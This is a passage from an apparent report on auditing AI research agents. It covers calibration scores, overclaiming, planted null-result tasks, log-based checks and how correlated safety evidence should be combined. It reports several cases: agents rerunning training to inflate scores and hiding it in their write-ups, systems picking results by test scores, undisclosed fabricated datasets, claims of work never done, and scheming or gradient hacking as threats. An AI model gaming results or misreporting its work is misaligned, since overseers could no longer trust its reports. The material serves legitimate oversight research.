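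Suppose an agent assigns 90% probability to claims that are true 80% of the time. An auditor needs about 85 such claims to be resolved to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. If 85% of the claims are true, the auditor needs about 315.

These figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims from the same report usually aren't. If an auditor draws five claims from each of 20 reports, and outcomes within a report have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 claims carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. To account for this, *Blind Spots* resamples whole tasks instead of single attempts when it calculates its intervals, and an auditor can resample whole reports in the same way.

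### Looking calibrated without knowing much

An agent that always states the base rate, the overall share of claims that are true, is perfectly calibrated. In the invented case, it would answer 65% to everything and have a reliability penalty of zero. Its resolution would also be zero, so a reader could not use its probabilities to choose which finding to act on.

A subtler way to improve a score is to add easy claims. If the invented agent adds 300 trivial claims to its record, such as the number of prompts in a benchmark, gives each 99%, and is right about 297 of them, its Brier score falls from 0.242 to 0.068, although its judgement of the original 100 claims is no better. The usual safeguard, comparing the score with that of always stating the base rate, doesn't catch this. The base rate for all 400 claims is 90.5%, and always stating it would score 0.086, so the padded record appears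 to show skill when it shows only that the agent can tell trivial claims from serious ones.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) similarly argues that when agents state their confidence at every step of a task, a pooled score mixes real foresight with differences in difficulty and progress through the task. The remedy is to score each kind of claim separately and let the auditor, not the agent, decide which claims count.

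### How well current models predict their own success

The published results are mostly for coding, mathematics and question answering, not for claims in alignment reports. They nearly all show overconfidence.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks and then had each judge whether finished solutions were correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked newer models how confident they were in their answers to questions.

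| Source | Model and task | Average stated probability | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, software | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex, software | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, software | 61% | 27% |
| *Clean Scores* | GPT-5.6 Sol, questions | about 98% | about 82% |

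Claude Fable 5 did better in the last of these studies. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was hard to find among other material.

The model's probabilities for the conjectures were poor but still contained information. Khaitan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.351, far worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Splitting the score by the study's five probability bands gives a reliability penalty of about 0.27, resolution of about 0.01 and uncertainty of 0.09. But the model gave a randomly chosen solved problem a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Someone with money for only a few attempts would do well to start with the problems it gave the highest probabilities.

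The size of the gap partly reflects how the team chose the problems. The model kept only problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, so the list favours problems where it had overestimated its chances. The solved problems were also not independent, since one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three.

Agreement between models is weak evidence too. Before the work began, Kaddour and colleagues asked all three models whether an attempt at each software task would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Telling the models to look for bugs in a finished solution reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this instruction lowered estimates for good and bad solutions by nearly the same amount, so the model was less optimistic but no better at telling them apart.

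### How well models predict experimental results

Research agents also have to predict what an experiment will show. Bansal and colleagues gave five models the code and current score for a machine-learning task, along with a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best across 269 ideas. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and the squared correlation (R²) between its predictions and the results was 0.49. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time and had an R² of 0.13.

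The 82% may overstate the models' ability, because the team had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. In real research, nearly every proposal is meant to help, and picking out the ones that won't is probably harder. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas.

Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When the true change was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But a report's reader sees the prediction and wants to know the outcome, and large predicted changes tended to be overestimates. The slopes of the two fitted lines, prediction on outcome and outcome on prediction, multiply to R². For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49 and the first slope was 0.61, so the second is 0.49 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.8. This means that readers should have expected a change of about 0.8 standard deviations when Opus 5.5 predicted 1, and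 about 0.6 when Kimi K3 did. Both results can hold because the largest outcomes were partly due to luck, which nobody can predict.

*SciPredict* reported worse results in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered 14–26% of questions correctly, about as well as human experts at 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated. In terms of the Brier score, the models had almost no resolution. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are about a year old.

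*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026. Without a search tool, the best model scored 55 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50.

Models predict experimental results better when they can consult past results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. In some tests, this knowledge helped more than switching to another model or increasing the reasoning effort. A developer who keeps a record of resolved claims can therefore use it both to score an agent and to help the agent make better predictions.

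### How agents judge their own papers

A separate AI agent reviewed the drafts written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents. It saw only the paper and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance and usually gave a "Weak Reject". The human experts were harsher, giving one paper "Reject" and the other "Strong Reject". A more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

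The agents' reviews were rightly critical but too mild, and Kirgis and colleagues think harsher ones might have led the agents to change course. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

The study also collected probabilities before the runs. Twelve of the coauthors gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance and a 60% chance that the agents would produce some minor finding of interest. The first didn't happen and the second did, which gives Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16. Two outcomes are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, but recording the forecasts stops people from claiming afterwards that they had expected the result.

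### How often models guess

A report also depends on facts the agent recalled rather than measured, such as how a benchmark was built. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know such a fact. It defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals.

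According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in October was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong. Opus 5.5's published scores imply that about 65% of its responses were correct and 17% were wrong, so it gave more correct answers than Carbon but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

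An agent's record should also include the settings it ran with, because they can affect its results. Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort, but the benchmark's current page lists 4% at medium effort.

The benchmark doesn't require agents to state probabilities, so it can't measure calibration. A wrong guess stated as fact can mislead a reader, but labelling it "20% likely" prevents most of the harm. An auditor who sees a high guessing rate should check whether the agent labels its guesses.

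### What readers take from the wording

Readers may judge an agent's accuracy by its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

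The team then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, which they read from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. According to UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the published study, a low-confidence answer began with a phrase like "I am not sure the answer is A". This narrowed the gap between the participants' confidence and the model's, and helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

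The 301 participants were members of the public, most of whom knew little about the topics. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Research managers reading about their own field might be harder to mislead. But automated researchers write long reports, so the effect of length is a reason to print the probability beside the claim, before the explanation.

### Recalibration

Recalibration means adjusting an agent's future probabilities according to its past record. The simplest method replaces each stated probability with the share of the agent's past claims at that probability that were true. For the invented agent, 90% becomes 70%, 70% becomes 65%, and 50% becomes 55%.

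On the original 100 claims, this removes the whole reliability penalty and lowers the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.2245. That is only slightly better than the 0.2275 for always answering 65%, because the agent's resolution was so low. The improvement would probably be even smaller on new claims, since the 70% is estimated from only 40 claims.

Platt scaling needs less data because it fits a smooth curve to the whole record instead of treating each level separately. It works with log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which stretch out the scale near 0% and 100%:

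corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × stated log-odds

The record determines *a* and *b*. A negative *a* lowers every estimate, and a *b* between 0 and 1 moves the log-odds towards zero.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2 Codex's judgements of finished software, which cut the average gap between its stated probabilities and its success rates from 42 points to 1. But the method can't improve how a model ranks its claims. GPT-5.2 Codex gave a working solution a higher probability than a faulty one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the correction, its probabilities were close to those of an agent that answers 35% to everything.

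A correction can improve resolution only if it uses information beyond the stated number. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) train a simple model on features of an agent's whole run, such as how its confidence changed from step to step. This improved both calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures across eight benchmarks. An auditor of research agents could try similar features, such as the number of methods the agent tested before it found one that worked.

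### New kinds of claim, and claims nobody can settle

A correction assumes that the agent's future errors will resemble its past ones. This is reasonable for more claims of the same kind from the same agent, but much less safe for new kinds, because a model's accuracy can change sharply between tasks that look alike. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's predictions had an R² of 0.81 on one task with tabular data and 0.02 on another that involved classifying leaves.

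An auditor can test whether a correction works on new kinds of claim by fitting it on some kinds and applying it to another. If a correction based on claims about reruns also improves the agent's probabilities for claims about other benchmarks, that is some reason to try it on claims about larger models. If it makes them worse, the agent's probabilities for claims about larger models should be reported uncorrected, with a note that nobody has tested them on claims of that kind.

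This test is impossible for claims that nobody can settle, such as the claim that a model is honest where reviewers can't detect a lie. Suppose the invented agent gives that claim 90%. Replacing the 90% with 70% could still overstate the agent's reliability, because the 70% describes only how often certain measurable results recurred. The agent might be right about undetectable lies far less often, since developers can't easily train an agent out of errors that no one detects.

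The nearest substitute is to test the agent on models with planted answers. An auditor can train some models to hide a goal and leave others alone, then ask the agent for the probability that each model has a hidden goal. If the agent is wrong about a third of the models it rates at 95%, no one should rely on a 95% rating it gives a real model. A good result is weaker evidence that its ratings of real models are reliable, because the auditor can plant only the kinds of goals that people already know how to create, and the agent may find those more easily than goals that arose by accident.

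## Testing whether an agent overclaims

An agent can give well-calibrated probabilities and still mislead anyone who reads only its report's title and abstract. Suppose the agent in the honesty example gives its rerun claim 85% and its deployment claim 30%, and its record shows that both kinds of estimate are reliable. It then titles the report "Training honest language models". The title has no probability attached, so no scoring rule, including the Brier score, would penalise the agent for it.

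An auditor can ask the agent how likely its title is to be true as an ordinary reader would understand it. If the agent answers 10%, it should change the title. But the auditor would have to ask about every sentence that might mislead, and an agent that doesn't recognise an exaggeration will give it a high probability. Auditors therefore also need tests that compare what the agent wrote with what it did and found.

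### Forms of overclaiming

These examples are invented.

| Form | What the record supports | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Widened scope | One small model lied less on benchmark A | "The method makes language models more honest" |
| Correlation turned into cause | Among 20 models, those that reason at greater length lie less | "Longer reasoning reduces lying" |
| Dropped hedge | The result on benchmark B was unclear | "The gains extend to benchmark B" |
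| Undisclosed selection | The method was the best of 40 | "We propose a method and test it" |
| Unfinished work reported as done | The agent trained one of five planned models | "Results are averages over five training runs" |

Anyone with the full results can spot an overly broad claim, an unjustified causal claim or a missing hedge. Selective reporting and unfinished work may not be visible in the text, so an auditor needs the logs to find them.

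Real summaries by language models contain similar exaggerations. Two examples come from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). A study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", although women who make such choices may differ in other ways. Another study, a trial in young people with type 2 diabetes, compared two doses of dulaglutide with placebo for 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the duration.

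Agents can also overclaim from negative results. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. It would be dangerous for an agent to make the same mistake in a safety report by turning "our three tests found no hidden goal" into "the model has no hidden goal".

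### The arithmetic of selection

A useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. If an agent tests 40 useless methods, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

The more methods the agent tries, the better the best one looks. The last column of this table assumes that the measured drop in lying varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier example.

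| Useless methods tried | Chance that at least one looks significant | Average apparent drop for the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 40% | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 64% | 7.5 points |
| 40 | 87% | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 99% | 10.0 points |

The honesty method's measured drop was 12 points. If the agent had tried only one method and that method was useless, a drop that large would occur about one time in 740. If it had tried 40 useless methods, at least one would show a drop that large about one time in 19. The result is still some evidence that the method works, but far weaker evidence than it seems to a reader who doesn't know about the other 39.

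The 87% is only a rough guide to real searches. Results from methods tested on the same prompts are correlated, which lowers the figure. It is also lower, at 64%, if the test is two-sided and the agent reports only improvements. But scoring each of the 40 methods on three benchmarks with two metrics makes 240 comparisons, which raises the figure.

Trying 40 methods is fine if the agent reports all of them and corrects for how many it tried. It could require each method to pass at the 0.125% level, which is 5% divided by 40. It could also retest the winning method. The retest is a single comparison chosen in advance, so the ordinary 5% level applies.

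### Evidence that agents select and don't disclose it

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, measures whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing training method. The human technique they had to match came from a paper that neither model had seen.

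Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope.

When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention any.

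Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on, and described the new mechanisms in detail even though those mechanisms did little. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so an auditor who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing false.

These results come from one task and a few submissions, so they can't show how often agents behave this way. They do rule out one innocent explanation, that the agents didn't realise what reruns would do to the score. Owen and Bye leave open how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence, but an auditor can reject the inflated score without settling that question.

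Selection can also be built into the software that runs an agent. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four hidden failures: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

To test for the last of these, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five candidate experiments from each, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Researchers are supposed to choose between candidates using the training and validation scores and keep the test score for a final check. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and observed which candidate each system chose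 to report.

| System | Chose the best candidate: original, reversed | Chose the worst candidate: original, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, 43.5% | 1%, 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82%, 31.5% | 0%, 49% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. Only the test scores had changed, so both systems were using them to decide what to report. A test score chosen this way is too high for the same reason that the best score among 40 methods is too high. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old, but a developer can repeat the swap on any system that chooses between finished experiments.

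### Tasks with a planted null result

In a null-result task, the auditor makes sure there is no effect to find. For example, the auditor could use a benchmark scorer that marks 40% of answers as lies at random, and hide the scorer from the agent. No training method can then change the true rate, so any improvement the agent reports is false. An agent that notices the marks are random and reports a broken scorer has done well. The auditor could also label two copies of the same model "before" and "after" and ask the agent what the training changed.

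The auditor should mix these tasks with others in which the effect is real and already measured over many runs. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by never reporting an effect. Suppose three agents each complete 40 tasks of both kinds (the results are invented).

| Agent | Effects reported in 40 null tasks | Effects reported in 40 real-effect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 32 |
| Overclaiming | 18 | 38 |
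| Always hedging | 0 | 3 |

The careful agent's two false reports are about what chance would produce if it ran one test at the 5% level in each task. Chance would produce six or more only about 1.4% of the time, so an auditor who saw six should look for undisclosed selection or other errors. The careful agent also missed eight real effects, which is normal for experiments designed to have an 80% chance of detecting them. The hedging agent made no false reports on the null tasks, but that result is compatible with a true false-report rate of up to about 7%.

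Luo and colleagues used a similar idea, but set an upper limit on the correct result instead of making the effect zero. They invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so no model could have seen it in training. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A system that learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would mean something had gone wrong.

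The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had sometimes replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose the change. Luo and colleagues had designed the test to catch systems that look at the test data, but they found no sign that this system had done so.

An upper limit can't reveal every fault. In one run, Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset without disclosing it, but its score of 66% was below the 70% limit. Luo and colleagues found the problem by inspecting the work itself.

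Null-result tasks have a similar gap, because they test whether an agent reports an effect that isn't there but not how broadly it describes a real one. An agent could detect every real effect and still claim that each method works on all language models. Agents may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so audits should sample their ordinary work as well.

### Runs performed against runs disclosed

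An auditor can compare the number of training runs and evaluations in a report with the number in the computing system's records, which the agent can't edit. For the honesty report, the records would show 40 methods. If the report mentions only one, the auditor has found undisclosed selection without having to judge the science.

The count should cover the whole search. If five agents each try eight methods and a sixth reports the best, each of the five logs shows only eight attempts, but the reported result is the best of 40. The report should also give the count beside the claim it affects. A passing mention like Fable 5's would satisfy an auditor who only searched for the word "rerun", but few readers would realise from it that rerunning had changed the result.

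An auditor can use the same records to check whether the agent did the work it claims. The auditor lists every action that the report presents as complete, such as "we trained five models" or "we checked the transcripts by hand", and looks for a matching entry in the log. Lee and colleagues ran an integrity check on 135 papers, and claims of work that the agent never did were among the most common reasons for failing. None of the papers met all the conditions for its research problem. An auditor can also make one planned step impossible, perhaps by removing a dataset, and see whether the agent reports that it couldn't complete the step.

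Counting runs can't detect choices that didn't require a separate run. An agent can run one experiment, calculate ten metrics and report only the best one. It can also choose an easy benchmark before it runs anything. Anthropic's study had the agent freeze its description of the method before seeing results. This stops the agent from rewriting its reasons later, but it can still report only its best method.

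In another of their tests, Luo and colleagues had the two systems choose four benchmarks from a list of 20 with disguised names. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best known score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, the figure was 18%. Agent Laboratory picked the first four benchmarks on the list 82% of the time, although Luo and colleagues kept shuffling the order.

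The choice of metrics was similarly arbitrary. Luo and colleagues gave the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged for one to look worse on the test data. When the measure weighted by shape was listed first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other would have looked better. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead.

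Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is not evidence of deliberate cheating, but a reader who sees results on four benchmarks will assume someone had a good reason for choosing them. The simplest remedy is for a person to choose the benchmarks and main metric before the first run. If the agent has to choose, an auditor can give it the same task with the benchmarks listed in a different order and see whether its choice changes.

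### The abstract against the strongest supported claim

One rater reads the agent's methods, results and logs, but not the title, abstract or conclusion, and writes the strongest claim that the evidence supports. A second rater compares that claim with the agent's title and abstract, and marks the agent's version as stronger, equal or weaker on scope, cause, certainty and any recommended action.

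Peters and Chin-Yee ran a simpler version of this comparison on 4,900 summaries, which ten language models had written of articles and abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- applied a result to a whole category without a number or a word like "many", as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense
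- recommended an action

The models' summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the abstracts themselves. For 100 medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing one as summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors. The gap might be smaller in a comparison with summaries by press officers, because these experts were specialists writing for other specialists.

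When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request for a summary (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). The effect varied between models. This table shows the number of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that generalised where the original had not.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
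| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. A developer can't assume that "do not overclaim" will reduce overclaiming by an automated researcher, and has to test the instruction on the model that will receive it and again when the model changes. The newest models in this study date from early 2025, so its exact rates are a poor guide to current agents.

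The scoring method also needs fixing before reuse. For the four older models, in every condition with a breakdown, the number of summaries counted as broader equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. An agent could therefore score well by writing "the method made language models more honest", which is in the past tense but still far too broad. The researchers also judged summaries against the original text, so a model that repeated an author's exaggeration passed. An auditor needs to compare the agent's claims with the evidence.

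Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that present-tense statements about whole categories can lead to overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. In an alignment report, the remedy is to say which models the agent tested and how much the result changed.

#### Automatic scores for overstatement

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim in a paper from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The system takes claims from the abstract and introduction, finds the relevant text, tables and figures in the rest of the paper, and compares the two. A continuous score suits this problem because overstated claims are rarely outright false.

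The 10,641 claims used to train the system came from 872 machine-learning conference papers. Eight language models scored the claims, first from the paper alone and then again with each of its peer reviews. Seeing a review raised the score by an average of only 0.028. Models trained on these scores were better than untrained ones at finding evidence and detecting overstatement.

The evidence that the scores match human judgement is thin. Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise each rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. A developer could reasonably use such scores to decide which claims a person should read first, but not to pass or fail a report.

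The system also has access only to the finished paper. If the honesty agent described its winning method accurately and left out the other 39, the claim would match the paper's evidence and could score near 0. Human raters would make the same mistake if they compared the abstract only with the results the agent chose to report.

### Blind regrading

In blind regrading, independent raters receive the results, code and logs, but not the agent's identity, its grade or its summary of the findings. Each rater grades the main claims separately, and the auditor compares these grades with the agent's. If the agent's grades are higher on average over many reports, it is probably overclaiming. The auditor needs at least two raters per report, because the difference between their grades shows how much disagreement is normal.

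A second experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that raters need the logs. The team built an AI auditor with Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested it on 200 projects for each of the four failures. Half of the projects in each set contained the failure.

| What the auditor could see | Overall accuracy | Faulty projects detected | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
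| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. When it also had the logs and code, the share of faulty projects it detected rose from 32% to 67% for results selected after the test scores were known, with almost no change in false alarms.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low for the auditor to work alone. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be right. Real audits could also be harder than this test, because the prompts told the auditor which failure to look for, and the researchers had inserted some of the faults and changed the logs to match. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is more than a year old, and a current model would probably do better.

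The agent that did the work should not be one of the raters. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this bias might catch some errors in its own report, but its approval is little evidence that a claim is worded fairly. Hiding the author's name may not remove the bias, because a model might prefer its own style without knowing whose work it is reading.

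Blind regrading can't detect problems that don't appear in the records. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may miss misconduct that is never logged. Raters can also share the agent's mistaken belief about what a benchmark measures.

### The opposite fault

An agent can avoid overclaiming by hedging everything, but then readers can't tell what it found. David Africa, who graded one of the papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, complained that the writing was "dense and heavily hedged", often so much that it hid what the agent had done.

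In the invented results for the null-result tasks, the always-hedging agent makes no false reports, so an auditor who counted only those would rank it first. If missed effects count equally, the hedging agent makes 37 errors, the overclaiming agent 20 and the careful agent 10. If a false report counts four times as much as a missed effect, the careful agent still has the lowest total (16), followed by the hedging agent (37) and the overclaiming agent (74). A developer should choose these weights before the audit and may want different ones for different claims, since missing a real sign that a model is sabotaging its monitor could do far more harm than a false alarm.

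Comparing the abstract with the strongest supported claim can also detect excessive hedging, if raters record claims that are too weak. Peters and Chin-Yee found that in newer models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts, between 0 and 7 conclusions were narrower than the original, depending on the model and prompt, while between 8 and 73 were broader. Overclaiming was more common, but an agent trained only to avoid it could easily start hedging too much.

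A rater can judge whether a hedge is useful by asking what it gives the reader reason to doubt. "These results may not generalise" could appear in any report, whereas a research manager who reads "We tested one model with 2 billion parameters, and the result on benchmark B was unclear" can see which experiments to run next. An agent should keep hedges like the second and delete those like the first, even if the report then sounds more confident.

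## Combining many findings into one safety judgement

A developer can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of findings by treating them as independent when a single mistake could undermine all of them. This can happen even if every report has traceable numbers, calibrated probabilities and modest wording.

The most important conclusion is the overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues express as a probability that the next model is not scheming. The assessment can take the form of a formal argument, a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. If the next model will do alignment research itself, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to check that research well enough to assess the model after it. An error can therefore carry over from one generation of models to the next.

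### Where the correlation comes from

Findings are correlated when a mistake in one makes mistakes in the others more likely. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this correlation to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process.

Ten agents that agree may be repeating the same error. Copies of one model share weights, and different models often share training data. Agents trained against the same reward model, a system that scores their outputs during training, pick up its biases.

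Reviewers can share biases too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that one of Anthropic's risk ratings for Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Colleagues use the same tools and talk to one another. If their answers had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), all 16 would carry about as much information as three independent answers.

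Studies can also share assumptions, methods and concepts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. One outside partner built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anyone who read the transcripts as behaviour inside a simulation made the same mistake.

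Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million and found nothing else as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of this search had flagged, so it may have shared some blind spots with the models it was checking.

Some correlations between findings are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal workings. Others are harder to see, because three findings can depend on one another even if no two of them do. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record how each one lands and whether they match. We can work out any one of these three facts from the other two, but not from just one of them. An auditor who compared papers only in pairs would miss this kind of dependence.

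Correlations can also appear suddenly. A model might learn gradient hacking, which means behaving during training in ways that control how training changes it. Every paper that relied on this being impossible would then fail at the same time.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Their example gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented.

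Suppose each paper has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. A favourable result then triples the odds that the model is safe. If we start at even odds and treat ten favourable papers as independent, the odds become:

(0.9 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

This is a 99.998% probability that the model is safe.

Now suppose all ten papers assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and that there is a 20% chance this is false. If it is false, a dangerous model does as well in the tests as a safe one, so each paper has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result either way. The chance of ten favourable papers is:

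- if the model is safe: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- if it is not: 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.070

The probability that the model is safe is 0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.070), or about 83%. The chance that it is dangerous has risen from about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 6, although nobody has found a fault in any individual result.

| Favourable papers | Probability of safety if independent | With the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
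| 1 | 75% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% |
| 3 | 96% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 83.3% |
| 100 | Almost exactly 100% | 83.3% |

The agents' papers can multiply the odds of safety by at most 1 ÷ 0.2, or five, no matter how many they write. The 0.2 is the chance that the assumption is false *if the model is dangerous*. The example uses 20% for both safe and dangerous models, but a scheming model has a reason to behave well in tests. If the assumption would fail for 60% of dangerous models, ten favourable papers would leave the probability of safety at only about 63%. A grader should therefore estimate how likely the assumption is to fail for a dangerous model, not for models in general.

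A run of favourable results is also a reason to doubt the tests. In the 20% case, ten favourable papers raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%, because tests that can't detect danger are more likely to produce ten favourable results in a row.

### Rules for whoever combines the findings

1. **List the shared assumptions.** For each paper, write down what has to be true for its result to bear on the model's safety. Include the scorer, the test environment and the model that ran the experiment. Any assumption that supports several papers belongs at the top of the assessment.
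2. **Grade the assumption as well as the papers.** It needs its own probability and evidence grade. If a separate test had lowered the chance that the assumption was false from 20% to 2%, the same ten papers would have supported a 98% probability of safety.
3. **Look for evidence of a different kind.** One more favourable paper that is just as strong but doesn't need the assumption would raise 83% to 94%. Ninety more of the original kind would add almost nothing. If the ten papers had been split evenly between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being false, they would have supported 96%.
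4. **Don't count papers.** Report how many separate lines of evidence there are and what each depends on.

The assessment should give the probability and the reasons for it. The decision whether to deploy should be a separate step, just as GRADE separates certainty from recommendations.

### Tools for combining evidence

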